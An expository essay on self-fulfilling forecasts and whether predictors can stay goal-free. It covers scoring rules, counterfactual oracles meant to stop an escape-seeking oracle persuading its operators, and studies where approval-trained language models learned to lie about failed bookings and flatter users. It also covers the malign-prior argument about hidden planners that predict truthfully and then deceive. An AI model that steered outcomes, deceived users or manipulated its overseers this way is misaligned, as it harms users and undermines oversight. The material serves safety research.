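The only accurate forecast has the worst score. Forecasts that the app will certainly fail or certainly succeed score best, though each is wrong by ten percentage points, because the large reduction in uncertainty outweighs the small penalty for inaccuracy. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes the same possibility in a much more general setting. A predictor can have the greatest possible loss even if it is calibrated in a demanding sense, with events happening as often as it predicts across many subgroups of cases.

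The slope of the expected loss shows where the pressure comes from:

2(*p* − *f*(*p*)) + *f*′(*p*)(1 − 2*p*)

The accuracy term, 2(*p* − *f*(*p*)), pulls the forecast towards the truth. The steering term, *f*′(*p*)(1 − 2*p*), exists only because the forecast changes the event's probability. It pushes *p* away from one half when a higher forecast makes the event more likely. For the payment app at *p* = 0.6, the accuracy term is 0.04 and the steering term is −0.16, so the slope is −0.12. The forecaster can therefore lower its loss by raising its forecast above 0.6, away from the truth.

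Even weak influence can distort a forecast. Suppose each extra ten points of announced probability adds only two points of real probability, and the one fixed point is 0.8. Announcing 0.9 then gives the lowest loss, although the true probability becomes 0.82. The loss is only slightly lower than at the fixed point, 0.154 instead of 0.16, but a system that actually minimises its loss will still announce 0.9.

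### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) began the machine-learning study of these problems. It opens with the example of a bank that estimates a high risk of default and therefore charges the applicant a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper's notation, D(θ) is the data that appear once an institution uses a model with settings θ. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss after everyone has reacted to it. Stable models correspond to fixed points, and optimal models correspond to the forecaster that announces the bank run.

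They show with a biased coin that the stable and optimal predictions can differ. To use illustrative numbers, suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and the chance of heads rises by two percentage points for every ten points the forecast rises above 50%. A model that ignores its own influence predicts 70%. The stable prediction is 75%, which is accurate. The optimal prediction is 83%, but the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time.

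Repeated retraining finds the stable prediction here. The institution announces 0.70, observes heads 74% of the time, announces 0.74, observes 74.8%, and soon settles at 0.75. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is smooth and curves sharply enough around its minimum. They also show that convergence can fail if any one of these conditions is missing. If a forecast above one half guarantees that the event won't happen and a forecast below one half guarantees that it will, retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

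"Performative Prediction" tests its theory on a simulated lender, using real credit records. Applicants changed features such as their number of open credit lines to look safer, and the lender retrained its model on the altered records. The model settled within a few rounds when applicants could change little, and diverged when they could change a lot. The simulation leaves out cases like the bank run, where the forecast changes the outcome itself, because applicants' changes affected how risky they looked but not whether they defaulted.

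Perdomo and colleagues regard low loss as desirable, as a lender would. They prove that, for suitable loss functions, all stable and optimal models lie close together, within a distance proportional to the strength of the influence. This suits their aim, but for someone who wants a predictor without goals, the optimal model is the one to avoid, and the theorem shows only that steering cannot move a forecast far when the influence is weak.

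### How far the best-scoring forecast lies from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a better scoring rule could solve the problem. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it, so the honest forecasts are the fixed points.

They show that for every strictly proper scoring rule (a proper rule with no ties for the best score), there are situations where the honest forecast does not score best, even when only one fixed point exists and the world dampens the forecast's influence. If *f* is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, there is zero probability that any best-scoring forecast strictly between the extremes is honest. The slope formula shows why for the Brier score. The accuracy term is zero at an honest forecast, so that forecast can be optimal only if the steering term happens to be zero too.

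The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. With two outcomes and the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast misses the truth by at most the slope of *f* times the forecast's distance from one half. A slope of 0.2 permits an error of up to ten percentage points. In simulations where *f* was linear, Oesterheld and colleagues found cases that reached this limit for slopes up to 0.5. In 948 random situations they generated with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring list of probabilities lay an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true list. These are toy models, and nobody knows what *f* looks like for a real forecaster with millions of readers.

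For questions with two outcomes, designers who know a limit on how strongly forecasts affect the event can in principle choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as they like. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any such rule must reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, which they compare to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee such accuracy. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had earlier constructed a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but in a narrower model with two outcomes and audits.

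Even a perfect rule of this kind would only make the forecaster honest. If there are several fixed points, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest. A designer could make it favour the lowest probability of a bank run, but the forecaster would then have a preference about bank runs, and proponents of nonagentic AI hoped to avoid such preferences.

### Making forecasters compete

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, uses the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. No single forecast for these patients can be accurate. If the system forecasts 90%, the patient gets the extra care and the risk falls to 20%, but if it forecasts 20%, the patient doesn't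 get the care and the risk stays at 90%. A forecast of 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger the extra care, gets the best score.

The unit could instead ask for the risk with care and the risk without it. Each question now has one true answer, but the predictor has a new way to influence what happens, because only the forecast for the chosen treatment is checked against an outcome. If the predictor answers truthfully, the unit provides the care and the expected Brier loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the predictor claims that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, the unit withholds it, nobody tests the claim, and the truthful forecast of 90% without care has an expected loss of only 0.09. Othman and Sandholm had already proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when a single forecaster advises a decision maker who always picks the option that looks best.

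Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each relative to the others. With two, a forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus its rival's. If both are truthful, each gets zero whichever treatment the unit chooses, so neither gains from making patients more predictable. Suppose one claims the 95% while the other truthfully says 20%. The unit follows the more favourable forecast for each treatment and provides the care, which tests the false claim. The false forecaster's expected loss is 0.75² + 0.16 = 0.72, compared with 0.16 for its rival. If both lie, either can outscore the other by switching to the truth.

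Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this contest the decision maker takes the action it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. He concludes that developers are unlikely to get honest incentives by accident. In an experiment with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, he trained networks in a way that deliberately exposed them to the benefits of steering. Networks trained without competition became more accurate about the actions the simulated user took but less accurate across all possible actions, and the user's gains levelled off early. Zero-sum training prevented this. It also removed steering that a network had already learned, and one version worked faster than taking away the incentive.

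The main proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which real systems never will. The experiment relaxes this assumption by using slightly different predictions from one network. The results are good, but the world it models is very small. Each forecaster also still tries to maximise a score. The method removes the reward for steering if a system aims only to maximise that score, but it does not protect against a system with some other aim.

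### The counterfactual oracle

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong proposes scoring an oracle's answer only when the answer cannot affect the event it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe this design, the counterfactual oracle, in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape, and that at least one of the answers it could give would persuade people to release it.

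1. A person asks about something that a machine can measure later, such as whether a certain bank will suffer a run this month.
2. The oracle produces its answer. A random device then decides whether to erase it, with a small probability such as one in a hundred.
3. If the device does not erase the answer, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.
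4. If the device does erase the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system keeps a hidden copy, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule.

The reward is therefore *I* × *S*, where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and *S* is the score. The oracle can be rewarded only in episodes where nobody reads its answer. In those episodes the answer cannot affect the event through its readers, so McCarthy's assumption holds wherever the score counts. The best answer is the event's probability given that the answer is erased. The oracle would get no reward for a message persuading the operators to release it, because they would read the message only in episodes where the reward is zero.

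In the bank example, suppose that the probability of a run is 0.30 when no forecast appears. The oracle forecasts 0.30, the newspaper prints it, depositors stay calm, and the forecast is accurate. In the intensive care example, the patient receives ordinary care and faces a 90% risk if nobody reads the forecast, so the oracle forecasts 90%. The doctors read this and provide extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%. The forecast no longer matches the patient's risk, but this result is arguably better than an accurate forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future dangers want self-defeating prophecies.

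Armstrong and O'Rourke also trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction was erased before anyone saw it, each company earned a fixed baseline. When the public saw it, the company earned 70% of the baseline plus 60% of the predicted profit, so a company with a baseline of 6 and a prediction of 6 earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero in the erased episodes but not in the public ones, where every profitable company earned 30% more than the oracle had predicted. An accurate public forecast for the company with a baseline of 6 would have been 10.5, but the oracle was not rewarded for finding it.

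The oracle therefore predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. How much this matters depends on the answer's effect, which could be large if many people rely on it. Withholding the answer may also have effects of its own. Once depositors expect a monthly forecast, a month without one could alarm them, and the oracle would then be predicting the effects of the missing forecast.

Learning is also slow, because the oracle learns only from erased episodes. If one episode in a hundred is erased, getting 2,000 scored answers takes 200,000 questions, and each scored answer has to wait for its outcome. More frequent erasure speeds up learning but wastes more answers. Each time the device erases the forecast for one of the high-risk patients above, that patient faces a 90% risk of death, which a doctor with the forecast could have cut to 20%.

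For some questions, the world in which the oracle's answer is erased contains no outcome to score it against. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer is erased. The problem is worse for a question such as "What could the finance minister say to calm depositors?", because the suggested speech can succeed only if the minister reads it. Much of what people want from a very capable system is advice of this kind.

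Other oracles can also spoil the design. If the operators ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, the first may predict that they will read the second oracle's answer, and its own answer will then depend on how that second answer influences events. Operators therefore have to avoid repeating an erased question, and organisations that run separate oracles would have to coordinate their erasures. A participant in the online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* raised a more basic doubt about how anyone could build an automatic scorer and a container that are secure against a superintelligence. The guarantee depends on both. An oracle that could corrupt its scorer could gain reward in the erased episodes without predicting anything.

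*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only inside the model that the system uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. But the answers are only as good as the system's model of a world where nobody reads them. Armstrong's *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019) replaces the reward-seeking oracle with a plain sequence predictor. This matters to the dispute over nonagentic AI because the original oracle still has a goal, and its design only ensures that steering events doesn't serve that goal.

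Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a low-bandwidth oracle for cases where people do need to read the answer. It can only choose from a short list of answers its operators consider safe, and its reward depends only on the current question. This makes it hard for the oracle to talk anyone into releasing it, but it doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. In the bank run, the single word "yes" is enough to empty the bank. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against questions where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

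### What the examples assume

The forecasters who steer in these examples all choose the forecast that will give them the lowest loss once people have reacted to it. Fitting past data does not by itself produce such a forecaster. Suppose a network learns from records of 1,000 banks, 300 of which suffered runs, and nobody published a forecast for any of them. If nothing in the records distinguishes the banks that suffered runs from the rest, the network does best by predicting 0.30 for every bank, for a loss of 0.21. Predicting 0.98 would give a loss of 0.67 on the same records, because the prediction cannot cause runs at banks that have already survived.

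Ordinary fitting treats the outcome as given, even if the outcome was a response to the forecast, so it uses only the accuracy term of the slope formula. If two systems start by announcing 0.6 for the payment app, the one that minimises its realised loss moves up to 1. The one that repeatedly fits the latest outcomes moves to 0.58, then to 0.564, and eventually back to 0.5, even though its loss increases at every step.

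Without the steering term, a system has no incentive to influence events, but its forecasts still influence them. If a fitted system happens to start at 0.6 in the bank example, depositors panic, runs occur 98% of the time, and the system settles on 0.98. The customers lose their savings just as they would with a scheming forecaster. A start at 0.4 would have led to 0.30 and a calm month. Oesterheld and colleagues consider such procedures potentially safer because the choice between fixed points depends on accidents such as the starting value and serves no goal. Operators can therefore change the starting value without the system working against them, though they still have to notice that it matters.

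Readers of Demski's story disagreed about which kind of forecaster the Predict-O-Matic was. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a machine-learning system would by default treat itself as one more object in the world. It might learn that a certain box makes influential predictions, but while working out an answer it would not yet know what that box was about to predict. One commenter replied that training favours simple networks, and that a network that had to model itself could save space by using the same machinery to predict and to represent the predictor. Another, Lukas Finnveden, found that he and Maxwell had been imagining different training procedures. He agreed that a network trained on data it could not affect, and then frozen, would probably not look for fixed points. But if its developers let it make live predictions and scored it by what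 happened next, he expected training to favour networks that looked for fixed points.

Demski thought the boundary was blurry. He imagined a man who often asks the machine what he will do next and tends to do whatever it predicts. The predictions that work best as suggestions come true most often, so the machine relies on them more, and the man's life becomes steadily more regular. Neither he nor the machine intends this, but together they behave somewhat like an optimiser.

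Hudson lists four ways a system could come to steer events through its predictions, even if its developers never trained it directly on the effects of those predictions. It might search for the prediction with the best expected score. Its developers, or the market, might keep whichever versions score best in use. A habit learned from historical data might generalise badly once the system can influence events. Or developers might build powerful systems by some method other than ordinary training, which adjusts a system gradually. Bengio and colleagues' design rule, consequence-invariance, forbids selecting systems by their results in use, but experiments must settle whether common learning algorithms produce steering when the incentive is present.

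## Learners retrained on data they have influenced

A news site that predicts which articles its readers will click can become more accurate by learning more about them. It can also become more accurate if its readers become easier to predict, either because their interests narrow or because the unpredictable ones leave. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs an auto-induced distributional shift. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted. The paper investigates which learning algorithms would learn to cause these shifts because the shifts improve the algorithms' scores.

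They distinguish whether an incentive exists from whether a learner responds to it. An incentive to change the readers exists whenever changing them would raise the learner's score. It is hidden if the learner would cause the change no more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the scoring rule stays the same.

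One of their tests is a simple prediction task. In each round the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. If its prediction for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number will be zero in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current round's expected loss but lowers the next round's by 1 if the first number normally has a variance of 1. Ordinary gradient training adjusts the predictions to reduce only the current round's loss, so both settle near zero.

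### A prisoner's dilemma against one's future self

Their other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both lose if both defect. Here the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the learner's reward by half a point in the current round and lowers it by one point in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner only on the current round's reward, so it passes the test if it defects. Cooperation would mean that something in the training had rewarded it for improving its own future circumstances.

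Learners trained with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely, passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it ranks them by their latest reward, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With the same rewards, the learners now often failed by cooperating. Failures were more common in larger populations (the tests used 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and when the rankings were more frequent.

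Part of the explanation is that a learner's ranking can reflect benefits from its earlier moves. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that maximised total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one round. But population-based training produced cooperation even with one-round intervals. The researchers' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round and is now benefiting from that. A learner that switches to defection among cooperators scores 1/2 once and then −1/2 in every later round, while the cooperators stay at 0.

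A single learner can make a similar mistake without any ranking. Q-learning estimates the average reward of each move from experience and usually picks the move with the higher estimate. In 10 of 30 runs, it ended up cooperating most of the time, and some failures persisted when the runs lasted 50,000 rounds instead of 3,000. Because the learner tends to repeat its moves, most of its experience comes from defecting after defecting, which earns −1/2, and cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0. It therefore attributes the effects of its previous move to its current one. These failures needed a contrived start, with one invented memory of defection and a first round that followed cooperation. Without that start, the learner came to defect in every run, so the experiment shows that the mistake is possible but not that it is common.

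Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the game after every round. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner in that copy, so the learner that cooperated gains no advantage in the ranking. Swapping reduced steering to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, and no Q-learning run ended up mostly cooperating. It worked less well with ten learners and a ranking after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

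### A simulated news site

The researchers also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small network learned to predict which article each reader would click, and the site chose its top article according to those predictions. Seeing an article at the top increased that type of reader's interest in the topic, and readers came back more often if the top article interested them. The network trained only on clicks and was not rewarded for changing the readers. The researchers compared 20 networks trained this way with 20 under population-based training, which replaced the least accurate networks with copies of the most accurate every ten steps.

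Over 20 trials, the networks under selection became accurate sooner than those trained ordinarily. Their readership and their readers' interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader usually dominated. The additional shift appeared only among networks with accuracy above 60%. Below that level, networks under selection showed less shift than those trained ordinarily, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive.

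This experiment is the most relevant to nonagentic AI because each network was only a predictor, and the pressure to steer readers came from the process that chose between networks. The simulation was designed so that recommendations would always change readers, even without selection, so the relevant evidence is how much more readers changed when selection was added. The pattern held across different settings as long as the reader types started about equally common and the readership changed faster than individual interests.

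Context swapping failed here because, once the copies of the site had different readers, a network that moved between them faced a different task each time. Swapping slowed learning when there was no selection, and with selection it did little to reduce the shift. This is a serious limitation because real groups of users differ too.

### Plain refitting

Most developers don't run population-based training. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (2025) describes plain repeated retraining as the default in many applications. Each new model is trained on data collected after the previous one was deployed.

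Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, works out where this leads, using the example of a video site that promotes videos with a high predicted watch time. Let *s* be the part of the watch time that depends on the video itself, and let *β* be the strength of the prediction's influence. If the site predicts *f*, people watch for *s* + *βf* minutes on average, and a least-squares refit makes that the next prediction:

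next *f* = *s* + *βf*

With *s* = 4, *β* = 0.5 and an initial prediction of 0, the predictions run 4, 6, 7, 7.5 and approach 8. The site's influence has doubled the watch time, yet no fit received any reward for increasing it. With *β* = 1.2, the predictions would grow without limit. A penalty *δ* on large predictions divides the right-hand side by 1 + *δ*, and retraining converges if 0 < *β* < 1 + *δ*.

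If the influence is equally strong for every video, the final predictions are proportional to *s*, so retraining preserves the ranking by quality. Unequal influence can distort that ranking. Two videos with *s* = 4 but influences of 0.5 and 0.8 end up with predictions of 8 and 20 minutes, and the second ranks higher only because promotion works better on its audience.

Hardt also shows how to measure the influence from three successive models. In the example above, the predictions change by 4 and then by 2, so *β* is the ratio of the changes, 0.5. An operator could use this to find out how much of a forecast's success comes from its own influence, although the method fails if tastes or the strength of the influence also change over time.

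A recommender can change people's preferences without learning anything. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 viewers simulated by language models used a recommender that offered only action and horror films. The viewers tended to rate those genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations, and to rate very different genres lower.

Findings from real users are less consistent. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reviews evidence that recommenders broaden what each person explores while concentrating total demand on fewer items, and other evidence that they narrow individual choices. Even a clear change in users' tastes would not show that training had rewarded that change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes that after repeated retraining it is hard to tell whether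 the system has learned its users' habits, the users have changed, or the system has changed their habits in ways that raise its score.

### Training on engagement or approval

Some systems are trained on data they have influenced. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a simulated recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that maximised long-term engagement. Simulated users with certain tastes behaved more predictably, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users towards those tastes. The long-term recommender scored 7.49 on engagement and the short-term one 5.71. But when the researchers scored the same choices by users' initial tastes, the long-term recommender got −0.08 and the short-term one 1.99.

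The recommender that maximised immediate engagement also shifted users' tastes, though less strongly. A penalty for moving users away from their original tastes, and from the tastes they would develop under random recommendations, reduced the long-term recommender's engagement to 5.28 but raised its score, measured by users' original tastes, to 6.21. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting that rewards manipulation, so the result is weak evidence of how often manipulation happens on real platforms.

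Language models can learn to manipulate without planning far ahead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a small, safety-trained model on approval from simulated users. Within a few iterations, it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded and to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful. In a therapy setting where only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their descriptions and treated everyone else appropriately. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

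These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Swapping learners between users would probably not have helped, because the approval came before a swap was possible. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, had little effect. When a second model filtered out harmful conversations, the first model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. All the users were simulated, and *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites evidence that simulated users can behave quite differently from people, depending on the task.

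Meta has trained a chatbot on user approval and tested it with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would receive a heart emoji. About 0.1% of replies did. They then used the classifier's predictions as part of the reward for training the chatbot. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version trained with the most weight on these predictions received 28% more hearts than the baseline. Its tone also became noticeably more cheerful, and too much training of this kind could produce repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

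The extra hearts show that training had selected replies for their effect on users, but they do not show that users' lasting preferences had changed. The classifier was an ordinary predictor fitted to past records and had no incentive to increase the number of hearts. The chatbot acquired that incentive when engineers used the classifier's forecasts as a reward.

### Choosing a version after release

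Whether training rewards steering depends on which data each model's score comes from.

| How developers train or choose a model | Is there a reward for steering? |
|---|---|
| Fit it once to a fixed archive | No, because the model cannot change past records |
| Refit it repeatedly to data it has influenced | No direct reward, although its influence can build up |
| Keep the version with the best results after release | Yes, if each version's score includes changes it caused |
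| Train its outputs on later engagement or approval | Yes, directly |

Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of a news site's click predictor. Half of the readers are sports fans, whose clicks both versions predict with 90% accuracy, and half are general readers, whose clicks both predict with 60% accuracy, so both score 75% on archived visits. After release, one version fills the front page with sport, and general readers fall to a fifth of its audience. Its live accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84%. A developer who picks the more accurate version will keep the one that drove general readers away, and may believe that it predicts better.

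A randomised comparison, or A/B test, doesn't remove the problem. Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike at the start, but each version's score then reflects the changes it causes in its own group. If the developer scores both versions on the same new records, neither benefits from an influence that only it had, but those records can still favour whichever version is more like the model that helped produce them.

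In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but live A/B tests showed that users liked it, so OpenAI released it. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release.

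According to a New York Times report quoted in *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, engineers had narrowed many candidates down to a handful, and one stood out in A/B tests because users preferred it and were more likely to return each day. OpenAI initially concluded that several changes had combined to cause the problem, so nobody can say how much came from the ratings and how much from the choice of version. Both signals were routine, and OpenAI did not test for flattery before release.

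Selection on this scale is much weaker than population-based training. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If engineers had picked each one from eight candidates based on live results, there would have been 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences of choices. That much selection is enough to favour a trait that already varies between candidates, such as flattery, but far too little to produce an elaborate plan from nothing.

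The pressure grows if developers can compare candidates without releasing them. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the classifier's average score on 10,000 stored prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions in live tests. Han and colleagues propose using that score, together with other checks, to decide which versions to release. A company could then screen thousands of candidates for their likely effect on users without live-testing any of them.

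A developer who wants only a predictor could avoid this by scoring every candidate on the same records and leaving out data on how people reacted to earlier models, in line with consequence-invariance. But the developer would then have to choose a candidate without knowing which one customers prefer.

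## Solomonoff induction and planners inside a predictor

Scoring every candidate on the same fixed records removes the reward for influencing events, but a predictor could still contain a planner with its own goal. If the planner predicted the records well, it could not be detected from its score. Critics of nonagentic AI worry that such planners will appear inside trained networks. The worry also applies to a mathematically ideal predictor, which has no training process but could contain planners within its hypotheses.

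### Every program as a hypothesis

The ideal is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the early 1960s. It treats all data as a string of bits. Its hypotheses are the computer programs that could have printed the string. A program *L* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The prior probability of a string *x* is

M(*x*) = the sum of 2⁻ᴸ over all programs whose output begins with *x*

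To predict the next bit, the method compares M(*x*0) with M(*x*1), the totals for the two ways the string could continue.

Suppose the data so far are "01" repeated fifty times. A 12-bit program prints "01" forever, and a 20-bit program prints "01" fifty times and then only ones. The first program is 8 bits shorter, so it has 2⁸ = 256 times the weight of the second. If no other program fit the data, the next bit would be 0 with probability 256/257, or 99.6%. A program's likelihood is 1 if it prints the observed data and 0 if it doesn't, so Bayes' rule eliminates every program that gets a bit wrong and leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged.

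If a 700-bit program generates the data, that program alone contributes 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ to M(*x*), so the true string always has a probability of at least 2⁻⁷⁰⁰, however long it becomes. The method's total logarithmic loss therefore never exceeds 700 bits. Giving the true next bit a probability of one half or less adds at least one bit of loss, so the method can do this at most 700 times. This guarantee limits the total error, but the errors can fall anywhere, including on the few predictions that matter most.

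No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction in full, because no general method can determine whether a program that has stopped printing will ever print again. Researchers study it as an ideal that practical predictors might approximate, as in the 2025 plan for Scientist AI.

### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the blog post *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016) that anyone who used this ideal for important decisions might be giving strangers control of those decisions. "Universal prior" is another name for Solomonoff's weights. Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) developed the argument in more detail.

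Xu begins with an invented programming language in which programmers must type every letter and digit ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to put ordinary code in quotation marks and add one command that runs it. The shortest program for a task can therefore be one that does the task indirectly. Christiano argues that the shortest program that prints our data might be one that simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants do the printing.

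1. Some very short programs compute whole worlds. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, shows how little code a rich world needs.
2. In some of these worlds, intelligent beings evolve and spread.
3. The beings study their physics and find that a short program could produce it. They realise that anyone who uses Solomonoff induction, in any universe, has their world among the hypotheses.
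4. They work out where a short program would be likely to read data from their world, such as one particular cell at regular intervals, and take control of those places.
5. They consider which predictions inform important decisions in other universes, pick one case at random, and write out the data that the predictor there has already seen.
6. If their copy is exact, their program survives every deletion. They keep predicting correctly until a decision comes up that they want to influence, then write a false continuation.

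Xu argues that a program can tell the truth and later lie without an instruction to switch, so it need not be longer than one that only tells the truth. The program contains only the laws of a world, and the beings who develop there choose when to start lying.

Xu estimates that the Game of Life, a starting pattern that could give rise to intelligence, and a rule for reading out data would together take about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though he allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The data behind an important decision would contain at least a million bytes. Although the description of the beings' world is tiny compared with this data, its length still matters because the relative weight of two programs depends on the difference between their lengths. A few dozen bits can give one program far more weight than the other, even if both are millions of bits long.

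Made-up program lengths can illustrate the comparison. These calculations count random choices towards a program's length, so an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance adds about ten bits.

| Program | Bits to set up the source | Bits to pick out our data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our universe, read at one particular camera | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| A simple world whose beings copy the data behind important decisions | 200 | 450 | 650 |

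The beings' program is 50 bits shorter, so it has 2⁵⁰ times the weight, or about 1.1 quadrillion times. This doesn't affect the predictions while the two programs agree. When the beings print a 0 where the honest program prints a 1, the predictor gives the 0 a probability within one part in a quadrillion of certainty. The true bit then arrives, and the predictor eliminates the beings' program by Bayes' rule. By then somebody has already acted on the false prediction, which uses up 50 of the 700 bits that the guarantee allows.

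The core argument for nonagentic AI is that neither the prior nor the likelihood ranks outcomes as better or worse. This is still true of Solomonoff induction, which only adds up weights and deletes programs. Yet at the crucial moment, its output is one that an agent selected for its effects. The beings inside the program choose the output to serve their goal, and it affects the world when people act on the prediction. The beings don't need to exist in the ordinary sense, because a program has a definite output whether or not any machine runs it.

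### Finding our data from another universe

The beings' program is shorter in the table only because finding our data adds little to its length. Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind dispute this step in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025). Christiano thought a rival could be shorter than the honest program, which must specify both the laws of our universe and the position of one camera in it. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings have to pick out the same camera, and if they choose at random, their chance of picking it is correspondingly small.

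Defenders reply that the beings care only about places where somebody is using predictions to make decisions, so they can leave out the insides of stars and clouds of dust. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) attributes the beings' advantage to this restriction, because it gives them most of the camera's location without making their program longer. The honest program in the table has to specify the whole location.

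Xu tries to estimate part of the saving. Solomonoff's weights depend on the programming language, and a world that takes few bits to describe in one language may take many in another. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a language that favours any particular group of beings, and that one decision in a thousand is important. If the beings ignore all other cases, they become a billion to a trillion times as likely to hit any given remaining target, which saves 30 to 40 bits. That would not make up for a world that takes 128 bits to describe. On these figures, the argument depends mostly on how much the beings save by leaving out places where nobody makes predictions, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

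Even a large saving in bits might not help the beings. Cohen and Hutter propose another program that describes the class of data sources somebody uses for important decisions, then picks out our camera from that class. It saves the same number of bits as the beings do without running their world, and it contains nobody with a reason to lie. If describing such sources took 120 bits, the program would be 120 + 450 = 570 bits long. That is 80 bits shorter than the beings' program, so it would have 2⁸⁰ times the weight.

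In an online debate with Cohen, Christiano replied that important decisions may be harder to describe than a signal that an advanced civilisation could control. The civilisation's members can see what is worth influencing by looking at a world, whereas a program needs a definition of it. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves the two sides comparing the lengths of programs that nobody has written. Every ten bits of error in either length changes the programs' relative weight about a thousandfold.

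The beings might also gain weight by running many simulations. Wyeth quotes an argument by Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, in which a civilisation with the same physics as ours runs a trillion simulations of our world. If it takes about as many bits to point to each simulation as to the original, the simulations together have a trillion times the original's weight. This has the same effect as making one program about 40 bits shorter, and it doesn't require the beings' world to be simpler than ours.

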